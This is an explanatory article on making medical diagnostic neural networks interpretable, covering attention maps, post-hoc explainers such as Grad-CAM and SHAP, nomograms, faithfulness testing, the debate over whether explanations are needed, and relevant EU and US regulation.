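# Making deep-learning diagnostic models interpretable to clinicians: attention maps, post-hoc explainers and nomograms

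## What a diagnostic network puts out and the three ways of explaining it

A diagnostic deep-learning model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. A computer adjusts the settings of these steps, called weights, on past cases until the results match the known diagnoses. Given a new patient's scan, tissue slide or medical record, the network returns only a probability, such as 0.83 for pneumonia. A radiologist who calls a shadow malignant can point to its ragged edge, and a colleague can dispute that evidence, but the network's probability doesn't show what evidence led to it.

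Diagnostic networks take different kinds of input. An image classifier takes one picture or scan, such as a chest X-ray, and assigns it to a diagnosis. In pathology the picture is a whole tissue slide, which can have billions of pixels, too many to process at once. Most pathology systems therefore cut the slide into patches, compute a summary of each patch and pool the summaries into one prediction for the slide, as Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. Other networks don't use images. The one in *A machine learning–based risk prediction framework for atypical hyperplasia and endometrial cancer* estimates the risk of cancer of the womb lining, or of its precursor, from a patient's records, including the thickness of the lining, bleeding after the menopause and the blood marker CA125.

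### From pixels to a network score

A computer stores an image as a grid of brightness values. Convolutional networks, long the standard kind for scans, pass small filters over that grid. At each position, the filter multiplies the nearby pixels by its weights and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The sums form new grids, and the next layer passes its own filters over those. After dozens of layers, the values represent large, intricate patterns instead of single edges. The network then averages each of the last grids into one number, called a feature. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a chest X-ray network that ends with 1,024 features. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. The network score is that probability or the total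 before conversion.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable multimodal machine learning model integrating transvaginal ultrasound and clinical features*, for example, studied 601 women past the menopause with a thickened womb lining, 92 of whom had a malignant lesion (they counted the precursor as malignant). They shrank each ultrasound image to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 in all, and ran it through four ready-made networks, which together produced 6,656 features. They used statistical selection to narrow these to 32, then combined the 32 in a weighted sum that gave each woman a single score.

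Anyone with the model file can print all of a network's weights. The image part of the knee X-ray model built by Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically integrated multi-modal transformer framework with cross-modal gated fusion and clinical nomogram*, has 98.7 million. But a weight deep in a network means nothing on its own, because it multiplies a value that depends on all the earlier layers. Training also rewards only the right final answer, so nothing in it pushes a single feature to match a finding that a radiologist has a name for. The ultrasound score has this problem even though its last step is simple arithmetic. A doctor could read all 32 coefficients, but learning that feature number 1,207 counts for 0.4 would still tell her nothing about the patient.

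### Logits and logistic regression

Probabilities are awkward to add because the total must stay between 0 and 1. Statisticians therefore convert a probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and take the logarithm to get the logit, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.25 and a logit of −1.39, a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.8 has a logit of +1.39. Logits can take any value, so adding terms on this scale always gives a valid logit.

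Logistic regression does exactly that piling up. Bonnett, Snell and colleagues, in *A guide to presenting clinical prediction models*, write it as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …

Here each X is a fact about the patient, each β is the change in the logit when that fact goes up by one unit, and α is the logit when all the X values are zero. In the ultrasound study's regression on clinical facts alone, bleeding after the menopause multiplies the odds of malignancy by 6.15, which adds 1.82 to the logit. If a woman's risk would be 10% without bleeding, it is 41% with bleeding and the same body mass index. If her risk would be 1% without bleeding, the same 1.82 raises it to about 6%.

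The last layer of a two-outcome network uses the same formula as the regression, but X stands for feature number 1,207 instead of a clinical finding such as bleeding.

### Two ways for a score to be good

A score can do well at ranking patients and badly at stating their risk, so there are two separate measures.

The AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it misses some gross errors. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use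 the example of ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but following the model would then mean withholding extensive surgery even from women who almost certainly have cancer.

Checking calibration reveals that kind of error. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 turn out to have the disease. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of ten-year heart risk with nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, despite its slightly higher AUC, would select 206, nearly twice as many.

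People also misread the AUC as a margin of error for one patient. Balachandran, Gonen and colleagues (2015) warn against this in *Nomograms in Oncology*. In their example, a model with an AUC of 0.78 gives a man a 70% risk of his tumour returning. The AUC does not mean that his risk is 70% "with 78% accuracy". Whether 70% is the right figure for him depends on the model's calibration.

Neither measure assesses the reasons for a prediction. A network can rank cases well and be well calibrated by relying on an image feature that has nothing to do with the disease, as long as the two keep occurring together.

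### Three routes to an explanation

Many newer networks contain a step called attention, which gives each patch of an image a weight that sets how much it counts when the network combines the patches. With three patches and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined summary consists mostly of the first patch. An attention map displays these weights over the scan or slide, and weights on the entries of a health record can be displayed the same way. The map shows where the model put weight, but not what it took from the heavily weighted patches or whether they pushed the probability of cancer up or down. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, also point out that raw attention gives only a partial view of how information moves through a network, because the network does much other computation around it.

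A post-hoc explainer is applied to a finished model to estimate which inputs affected its output. Grad-CAM, which is used for images, measures how strongly the output depends on the network's internal grids and colours the picture accordingly. SHAP divides a prediction into shares, called attributions, one for each input, and works for a list of laboratory values as well as an image. When Li and colleagues applied SHAP to their final model, the network score had the largest average share (1.12), followed by bleeding (1.00) and body mass index (0.26). An attribution identifies a contribution to the model's output but, as Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) stress in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, it does not by itself identify a cause or a useful treatment. For example, a large share for body mass index would not show that losing weight lowers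 a woman's risk of cancer.

Unlike the other two methods, a nomogram does not examine the inside of the network. *MRI-based deep-learning radiomics nomogram*, a study of endometrial cancer, used logistic regression to combine the network's probability with clinical characteristics and a second score computed from measured image properties, then drew the regression as a chart. Each predictor has a scale of points, and the total gives the patient's probability. The chart adds no prediction of its own. *Development of machine learning models for predicting postoperative hyperglycemia* describes its nomogram as "not a new model, but a visual tool". It shows a doctor how the network's score combines with age, symptoms and blood tests, and how much each counts for a particular patient. If most of a patient's points come from the network's score, the chart shows that the image mainly determined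 the result, but not which features of the image were responsible. The endometrial study used Grad-CAM to investigate that.

The routes can therefore be used together, as they are in the knee study. Huang and colleagues used attention to measure the weight between the X-ray and the clinical data in each direction, a method related to Grad-CAM to colour the X-rays, SHAP for the clinical variables, and a nomogram that joined the network's probability to six clinical facts such as age and previous injury. The network had already used those six facts, so the nomogram's points for age show only what age adds to a score that already reflects it, not the whole influence of age.

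Borra and colleagues distinguish models that are transparent by design, where a person can trace how inputs become outputs, from post-hoc techniques for explaining models that are not. Logistic regression is transparent, and so is a nomogram, except for the network score it takes as an input. Grad-CAM and SHAP are post-hoc. Attention does not fit neatly into either category, because its weights are part of the computation and don't have to be estimated, but the network around them is still opaque.

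It also helps to check which model an explanation describes. The framework for endometrial cancer from health records includes SHAP plots that explain its neural network and a nomogram that depicts a separate logistic regression, so a doctor who adds up points on the nomogram is not using the network.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a network gives a breast MRI a 0.91 probability of cancer, and the heat map (any coloured overlay of importance, whether from attention or from a post-hoc explainer) highlights the tumour. Someone then blanks out the tumour and runs the image again, and the network returns 0.90. The map was plausible, meaning that it looked right to a clinician, but it was not faithful, because it did not match what the model had used. The numbers are invented, but Poolpol and colleagues describe this possibility, in which altering the highlighted region hardly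 changes the prediction even though the map highlights the lesion.

Plausibility is easier to judge than faithfulness, which is probably why people so often settle for it. A radiologist can judge it by eye. For pneumonia, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) counts a heat map as plausible if it highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. For a heart-disease model that uses clinical data, it gives high blood pressure and cholesterol as plausible top factors. Judging faithfulness requires access to the model and an experiment on it. The simplest experiment is to blank out part of the scan, but this is imperfect because the altered scan is unlike anything in the network's training data.

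Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found that making a network's maps more plausible did not consistently make them more faithful. They retrained a network that sorts brain MRI slices into three tumour types, adding an objective that its Grad-CAM maps stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The maps became more plausible, with the brightest point falling inside the tumour in 36% of slices, up from 27%. But on three tests of faithfulness, which hide or restore parts of the image and record the change in output, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

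In the same study, both versions of the network were right more than 94% of the time for pituitary tumours, yet the brightest point on the map fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. Either the maps misrepresented what the network relied on, or the network was identifying the tumour type from something other than the tumour. The overlap figures are not enough to tell which. The second explanation is plausible, since earlier work had shown that the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice reveal the tumour type in this dataset.

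Sourget and colleagues found stronger signs of such shortcuts in chest X-rays. Networks trained on whole images did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs, and this held for all five conditions tested. An enlarged heart lies outside the lungs, so the result is unsurprising for that diagnosis. It is harder to justify for pneumonia, where the AUC stayed above chance until the mask covered the entire image. A heat map highlighting the lungs would give false reassurance about such a network, while a faithful map might highlight the edge of the film. Poolpol and colleagues call this kind of map clinically uninformative. That is fair as far as the patient is concerned, but the map would be very useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

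Attention maps have the same weakness. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They hid one small square of a chest X-ray at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. In MedGemma, a medical model of this type, squares that received more attention tended, if anything, to affect the answer slightly less (a rank correlation of −0.098, where 1 would be perfect agreement). An ordinary X-ray classifier with Grad-CAM did better on a related test. When the researchers restored its images piece by piece, starting with the areas the map ranked most important, its confidence recovered slightly but consistently faster than when they restored the pieces in random order.

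## Deciding what the explanation is for

How to judge an explanation depends on who wants it and why, and researchers often leave that open. For example, a map that highlights the edge of the film can help an engineer debug the model, but it doesn't help a doctor with a patient. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that people pursue incompatible goals under one name: getting users to trust a system, debugging it, and satisfying a regulator. Diagnosis adds at least two more goals, combining the prediction with other findings and explaining it to the patient.

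### Five jobs for an explanation

A developer needs an explanation to help check whether the network has learned something it shouldn't have. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 papers on whether medical AI needs explaining, describes a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Asthmatics in the data had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home could have discharged people who needed that care. For a developer, an explanation succeeds if it leads to a fault that an experiment then confirms, even if the picture makes no sense to a doctor. Grad-CAM or SHAP, run over many cases, suits this purpose, and attention maps can at least suggest where to look. A nomogram would have exposed the asthma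 problem, because its scale for asthma would have shown the condition lowering the predicted risk, but it can't expose a fault inside the network's score.

A doctor assessing a single patient faces the narrower question of whether to believe this prediction. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes the explanation here as a local plausibility check, in which she compares the model's apparent reasons with her own knowledge. The explanation succeeds if doctors overrule more of the wrong predictions without overruling more of the right ones. Attention maps and post-hoc explainers are the obvious candidates for this check. A nomogram can help a little, by showing that the network score and the clinical findings support opposite conclusions.

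Studies seldom measure whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart professionals about one patient, using a model that had predicted the patient's risk of sudden worsening from seven clinical values. The interviewees compared SHAP with two other explainers: counterfactuals, which describe a change in the inputs that would alter the prediction, and anchors, which give an if-then rule that is enough to determine it. Most preferred SHAP for its chart. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions and found anchors superficial. These preferences are useful to know, but everyone saw the same single prediction and rated their satisfaction with the explanations, so the interviews can't show whether any of the three helps a doctor catch a mistake. Haas and colleagues also cite a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half did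 not evaluate their explanations at all and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals.

Combining the prediction with other findings requires a calculation. Suppose the network gives a woman a 30% risk of cancer from her scan, and the doctor also knows that she has been bleeding. A nomogram shows how much the bleeding should change that estimate, which a heat map cannot do. The nomogram succeeds if the combined probability is well calibrated and ranks patients better than either source alone. Doctors who combine the findings mentally may count a fact twice, for instance by raising the risk for age when the network has already used age. SHAP can help by listing which clinical facts the network had as inputs and how much each contributed.

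Patients need a different kind of explanation. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) distinguishes the causal detail a physician uses to justify a treatment from the everyday account that links a patient's symptoms to causes she can understand. A reasonable test is whether the patient can afterwards say what the diagnosis is based on, how certain it is and what her choices are. A heat map can mark the area under discussion and a nomogram can show the probability, but neither identifies a cause.

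Writers disagree about how much of this a patient must know before she can consent to treatment. Some whom Blackman and Veerapen quote say that consent has only ever required knowledge of risks and benefits. Others say that hearing how the doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis can prevent denial and leave the patient some dignity. Blackman and Veerapen side with the first group, and point out that doctors already treat diseases with no known cause without anyone worrying about consent. That seems right about consent, but it doesn't fully answer the point about dignity. The doctor can often still explain how she reached the diagnosis, since her account may rest mostly on a biopsy or an examination and only partly on the network.

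The remaining purpose of an explanation is to meet a legal duty. It succeeds if it satisfies the text of the law, which requires less than many people assume.

### Rudin: build a model that needs no explainer

All of this assumes that the team starts with an opaque network. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that it shouldn't for high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case would itself be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the doctor can't tell whether her patient is one of them. Afroogh and colleagues build the same argument into their definition of explainable AI.

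The dilemma is strongest against an explainer that offers a simple stand-in for the whole network, and weaker against partial statements. "Hiding this region lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.30" can be entirely true of a network without being a copy of it. The important questions are then whether someone ran the test and whether the doctor reads more into the statement than it contains.

Rudin also denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. One paper in the review argues that powerful networks often owe part of their lead to quirks of the benchmark data, while a model with medical knowledge built into its structure should hold up better in a new hospital. Blackman and Veerapen answer that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best of them can at most match the best overall. That is true of the best models that could exist, but a team has to choose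 among the few it managed to train. With a dataset as small as the one in Li and colleagues' ultrasound study, a restricted model might well be more accurate because it has less room to fit chance patterns in the data. Blackman and Veerapen add that developers can control overfitting by testing on withheld cases. That helps with chance patterns, but withheld cases from the same hospitals contain the same shortcuts, so a network that relies on the edge of the film would still pass.

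Images are the harder problem for Rudin's position, because even a simple regression is unreadable when its terms are features learned by a network. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that classify a region by its similarity to stored training examples, so a doctor can compare the region with those examples. The doctor still has to find out whether the network's measure of similarity matches her own judgment.

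### Ghassemi: a map cannot justify one decision

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues raised a different objection in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They accept that explanations can help developers look for faults across many cases, but deny that current methods can justify a decision about one patient. Since a heat map doesn't show what the network found in the highlighted region, the doctor assumes it found what she would have looked for herself, and a map in the right place reassures her even when the network responded to something irrelevant in the same spot. The explanation can also be wrong, and usually nobody knows how often. They advise relying on thorough validation instead. Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, go further and want experts to certify systems by testing predictions against real outcomes.

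Validation measures accuracy across a population, so a doctor using a network that is right about 95 patients in 100 still doesn't know which five it gets wrong. One author in the review describes a physician whose diagnosis contradicts a black box as "in a rationally irresolvable situation", because she has no opposing reasons to examine. Another replies that a fallible explanation only adds one more thing that can go wrong.

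If a faithful heat map shows that a pneumonia prediction depends on a label in the corner of the film, the doctor has a good reason to set the prediction aside. If the map highlights the lung, she learns much less, since right and wrong predictions can both produce that picture. Ghassemi's objection therefore applies more strongly to using explanations to accept predictions than to using them to reject predictions. Unfortunately, many of these maps end up serving as reassurance. Haas and colleagues mention an experiment in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate overall but overruled the model's errors less often.

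### London: reliability is enough, as it is for drugs

The philosopher Alex John London goes furthest in putting accuracy ahead of interpretability. In his view, doctors understand few of the causes they deal with, and careful testing has often guided them better than theory. He therefore considers an opaque but accurate model "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". He argues that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to follow leads to missed diagnoses and avoidable deaths.

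He also has an answer to the asthma example. The data recorded how often patients died under the usual care, and asthmatics did well under it, so the model's estimate was correct. Given information about treatments, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But this answer doesn't help a hospital that was about to use the estimate for a different purpose. Checking how asthma affected the model's predictions was a quick way to notice that mismatch.

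Others who agree with London compare diagnostic models to drugs. Doctors prescribe metformin for diabetes and lithium as a mood stabiliser, although the mechanisms are partly or wholly unclear, because trials showed that the drugs help patients. The comparison does show that not knowing how a tool works is not, by itself, a reason to refuse it.

The comparison with metformin fits less well beyond that point. A metformin tablet is the same in every hospital, but an image depends on the machine, the room and the person who took it. The review cites a network for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Feedback can also take longer. A doctor can measure a patient's blood sugar some weeks after prescribing metformin and stop the drug if nothing has changed, but a cancer that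 a network missed may not be discovered for years.

Critics of the analogy also point out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led to her decision, and would reconsider it for someone unlike the people in the trials. With a network, she doesn't know which facts determined the output or how much each one counted. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can still compare her patient with the people in the training data. She can do this for age or ethnicity if the developer has published the figures, but not for a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Still, they are right that an explanation doesn't guarantee performance in a new place. A heat map would not have fixed the lighting in Thailand, but a trial in that hospital would have revealed the problem before patients depended on the result.

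Mattioli and Pelillo report two further replies to London. Christian Herzog holds that trust needs justification and accountability as well as accuracy. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to meet the scientific standard of offering causal hypotheses that an experiment could refute. None of the three routes meets that standard on its own, and the standard seems too strict for a tool that only estimates whether a disease is present. Mattioli and Pelillo take a more flexible view. They hold that attributions may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or a mechanism.

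London's case has a simpler gap. Validation usually measures the network alone, but the patient gets the decision of a doctor who has seen the network's output, and doctors treat that output differently from their own judgement. This objection applies as much to an explanation that hasn't been tested on doctors as it does to a bare score.

The 34 papers in the review disagree on whether a network must explain every prediction before doctors may use it, and they moved no closer to agreement over six years. Judging by the arguments, it doesn't need to if there is good evidence that it works in the hospital where it will be used. An explanation can still be worth having, but it has to serve a specific purpose well.

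### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main transparency duties on "high-risk" systems. A diagnostic network is usually high-risk if it is a medical device, or the safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. In the European Commission's official text, *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for the deployer, here the hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and the known risks, but they must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance and override the output. Neither article prescribes a particular technique, such as heat maps or attributions.

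These duties don't apply to diagnostic devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk systems in regulated products. A model already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission had proposed taking medical devices out of most of the Act, but Parliament and the Council dropped that idea in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The Commission can still limit particular duties where device law gives equal protection, and by 1 August 2027 it must publish guidelines on how to fit the two sets of rules together.

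*Article 86* of the Act, in the European Commission's text, gives people a "right to explanation" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them, but only for systems listed in Annex III. The right does not cover a network that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Patients may have a separate right under EU data protection law.

In the United States, explanation affects whether some software counts as a medical device. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts certain decision support for health professionals if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray network cannot qualify by adding a heat map. A model that uses only health records avoids that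 exclusion but must still meet the other conditions. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation, most of which a SHAP plot alone would leave out.

### Before building anything

1. Name the person who will use the explanation and the decision it could change. If nobody can, spend the money on validation.
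2. Fit a plain logistic regression on findings that doctors already record, and compare it with the network on patients from another hospital. The network may not be worth explaining.
3. Match the method to the job: attributions or attention maps for finding faults and questioning single predictions, a nomogram for combining the score with clinical facts, and ordinary language for patients.
4. Write down in advance what failure would look like, such as doctors overruling no more wrong predictions with the map than without it.
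5. If the job depends on what the network really used, plan the faithfulness tests now and decide who will have access to the model to run them.
6. Check which laws apply on the planned launch date, and draft the instructions for use alongside the model.

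## Showing a model's attention weights as a map

An attention map takes almost no extra work to make, because the network has already computed the weights by the time it returns a probability. A developer only has to save them and use them to colour the image. How much the colours mean depends on what the network does with each patch after weighting it.

### How a slide becomes one prediction

Pathologists don't have time to outline every tumour on thousands of slides, so most training slides come with a single label, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". Multiple-instance learning is the standard way to train on labels like these. It treats a slide as a bag of patches whose individual labels are unknown and, in its basic form, assumes that the bag is positive if at least one patch is.

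Older versions either scored every patch separately, which was easy to read but tended to be less accurate, or pooled the patches by a fixed rule such as a plain average, which hid the role of each one. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced the fixed rule with a weighted average whose weights the network learns. For a slide with N patches, it works like this:

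1. An encoder turns patch j into a list of features, z_j.
2. A small network turns that list into one raw score, u_j = wᵀ tanh(V z_j). Training sets the values in w and V, and tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1.
3. The softmax function turns the raw scores into attention weights, a_j = exp(u_j) / (exp(u_1) + … + exp(u_N)). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
4. The network pools the slide into one list of features, Z = a_1 z_1 + … + a_N z_N.
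5. A classifier turns Z into the network score.

For example, raw scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of 6, 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Gated attention, a common variant, also multiplies each tanh value by a learned number between 0 and 1, so the raw score can depend on the features in more complicated ways.

Ilse and colleagues tried this on 100 images of colon tissue. The network classified each image by whether it contained epithelial cells, the type in which colon cancer starts. Its AUC was 0.968, against 0.940 for plain averaging. In the example they show, the map largely matched the patches that held such cells, even though the network was trained with only one label per image. They called the weights only a "proxy" for patch scores. Researchers have since used such maps widely to check models and look for new signs of disease, but Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and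 colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that the maps' validity "has barely been investigated".

### The brightest patch can count for little

The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the classifier is linear, a plain weighted sum of the pooled features. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, show that the slide's logit is then a weighted average of patch scores, a_1 s_1 + … + a_N s_N. Here s_j is the logit that the model would give to a slide containing only patch j. Take three patches and leave out any constant term:

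| Patch | Attention weight | Patch score | Contribution to the logit | Logit if the patch is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| B | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 | 1.13 |

The contributions add up to 0.82, which converts to a probability of about 69%. Patch A has twice the attention of patch B but contributes only 0.12 of the total. Almost all the evidence for cancer comes from B, but an attention map would show B as dimmer than A.

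If patch A is missing, the softmax shares its weight between B and C, and the probability rises to 85% (last column). So A makes a small positive contribution but also lowers the probability, because it takes weight away from B. Chraki and colleagues give the general rule that a small increase in the raw score u_j changes the logit at a rate of a_j (s_j − μ), where μ is the slide's current logit. For patch A this is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.82), or −0.37, so putting more attention on the brightest patch would weaken the cancer prediction.

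Most real classifiers have further non-linear layers, which make even the contribution column inexact. In *Additive MIL*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues point out that two tumour patches with moderate weights might together determine the diagnosis in those layers. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) add that patches with low attention can still contribute a lot.

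Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a patch is evidence for or against cancer. If patch C had the weight of 0.6, it would be the brightest spot on the map even though it was evidence against cancer. Javed and colleagues give the example of benign mimics, healthy structures that look like cancer. A good model may need to give them a lot of weight to rule cancer out, and a doctor looking at the map would probably mistake them for the suspected tumour.

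The weights are also not specific to a diagnosis. Suppose the same network also scores a second type of tumour, for which the three patches have scores of 1.5, −1.0 and 0.5. With the same weights, their contributions are 0.90, −0.30 and 0.05. Patch A is the main evidence for the second tumour type but contributes little to the first, yet both diagnoses share the same map because there is only one set of weights. Some models solve this problem by learning separate weights for each diagnosis, but those weights still don't show whether a patch counts for or against the diagnosis.

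Location alone may also explain little, because the features behind a prediction can extend over much of the slide, as *SCALE* (2026) points out. Dark areas can still contain tumour. In *Towards Explainable End-to-End Prostate Cancer Relapse Prediction from H&E Images* (2021), every highlighted patch in an example slide lay inside the tumour that a pathologist had marked, but many other patches of the same tumour stayed dark. A doctor who used that map to judge the tumour's size would underestimate it.

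### Attention in a vision transformer

A vision transformer applies attention many times over. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, describe the usual design. The network turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers, and adds one extra class token that starts with no patch of its own. In every layer it computes three new lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i puts on token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key, and the full table of weights is

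A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is their length. Each token then receives the weighted sum of all the values. The network adds this to what the token held before, through what engineers call a skip connection, and passes the result through a further small network. After the last layer, the classifier reads only the class token.

A common version of the vision transformer has 12 layers, each with 12 separate sets of weights called heads, so a single image produces 144 tables of attention weights. The simplest map averages the heads in the last layer only and colours each patch by the class token's attention weight for it. Its weakness is that, by the last layer, the token at a patch's position also holds information from other patches.

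Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, is meant to trace that mixing back to the original patches. It averages the heads' attention tables in each layer. To account for the skip connection, it then averages the result with the identity matrix, a table in which each token puts all its weight on itself. It multiplies the tables of all the layers together, last layer first, and takes the class token's row of the product.

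Two patches and two layers are enough to see the difference. In the last layer, the class token puts 0.8 of its weight on patch A and 0.2 on patch B. In the first layer, the class token split its weight equally between A and B, A's token put all its weight on B, and B's token put all its weight on itself. After the averaging step, the class token's last-layer row is 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. Half of what sits at A's position came from B, so rollout gives

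A: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.325

B: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.425

The other 0.25 stays with the class token. The last-layer map makes A four times as bright as B, while rollout puts B ahead.

Rollout accounts for the mixing better, but still only roughly. It treats all heads as equally important and leaves out the values and the small networks between the attention steps. It also does not use the model's output, so a given image gets the same map whichever diagnosis is being explained. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, rollout produced more scattered maps than most other methods. Researchers can tie the weights to one diagnosis by multiplying them by gradients, which measure how strongly the output for that diagnosis responds to each weight.

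Although both kinds of map lie over the tissue, they don't show whether the network used the tissue's arrangement, such as the shape of a gland spread over several patches. The basic multiple-instance model can't use it, because the weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of the patches. Transformers and graph networks can use position, but often don't. Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, shuffled the patch coordinates of breast cancer slides and found that the AUC of several strong models hardly changed.

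### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known argument about attention, made by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), concerns text. They trained networks that weight the words of a text and then classify it, using hospital discharge notes among other texts. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when a word was left out. Jain and Wallace could also often shuffle the weights among the words, or find a very different set of weights, with hardly any change in the output. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights go with the same prediction, neither can be considered the reason for it.

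Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had swapped the weights after training, one text at a time, although a network learns its weights together with its other parts. They therefore trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while using weights as different as possible from the originals. This worked to some extent, better on some datasets than others. But when they fixed the weights inside a simpler model that read each word on its own, the original weights led to better predictions than the artificial ones, which showed that the original weights did contain information about which words mattered. On some datasets equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, and they argued that it makes little sense to ask whether attention explains anything in those cases.

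The two papers partly disagree about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to be the reason for the prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept one reasonable account among several. Ayyar and colleagues report a later position, that attention can be *an* explanation even though it may not be *the* explanation. A doctor who wants to know whether a prediction depends on the highlighted patch needs the stricter sense, and on that point Jain and Wallace seem to me closer to the truth.

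Their shuffling test can make attention maps look less reliable than they are, though. If a slide is full of tumour, thousands of patches look much alike, and moving weight from one to another doesn't change the prediction. The map is then one of many equally good maps, which is a milder fault than pointing at the wrong tissue. *ReaMIL* (2026) similarly notes that highly weighted patches can be redundant and may not be enough to reproduce the prediction on their own.

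Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with equal weights can easily be applied to pathology using the results of Chraki and colleagues. For finding breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, where the tumour may fill a tiny part of the slide, plain averaging (equal weights) had an AUC of 62.5 on a scale of 100, and standard attention had 98.7. For telling two types of lung cancer apart, the figures were 96.9 and 97.6. For predicting a mutation in the gene TP53 from lung slides, they were 74.5 and 74.0. An attention map for the lymph nodes therefore shows weights the model needed, but a team should hesitate before giving anyone a map for the mutation, because those weights brought no measurable benefit.

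### Tests in which the right answer is known

One reason the argument lasted so long is that nobody can say for certain which words decide the meaning of a text. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, avoided this problem by building artificial bags of 250 items and choosing which items determined the label. The items were random numbers, handwritten digits or measurements of single breast cancer cells. They then calculated how often a model gave a decisive item more attention than an irrelevant one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

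The average was between 0.75 and 0.80 when one decisive item was enough to make a bag positive, but between 0.59 and 0.75 when the label required two kinds of item together. The averages also hid some complete failures. On the simplest random-number task, all the selected models classified the validation bags perfectly, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them, yet for one design the figure differed by 0.74 between the best and worst training runs.

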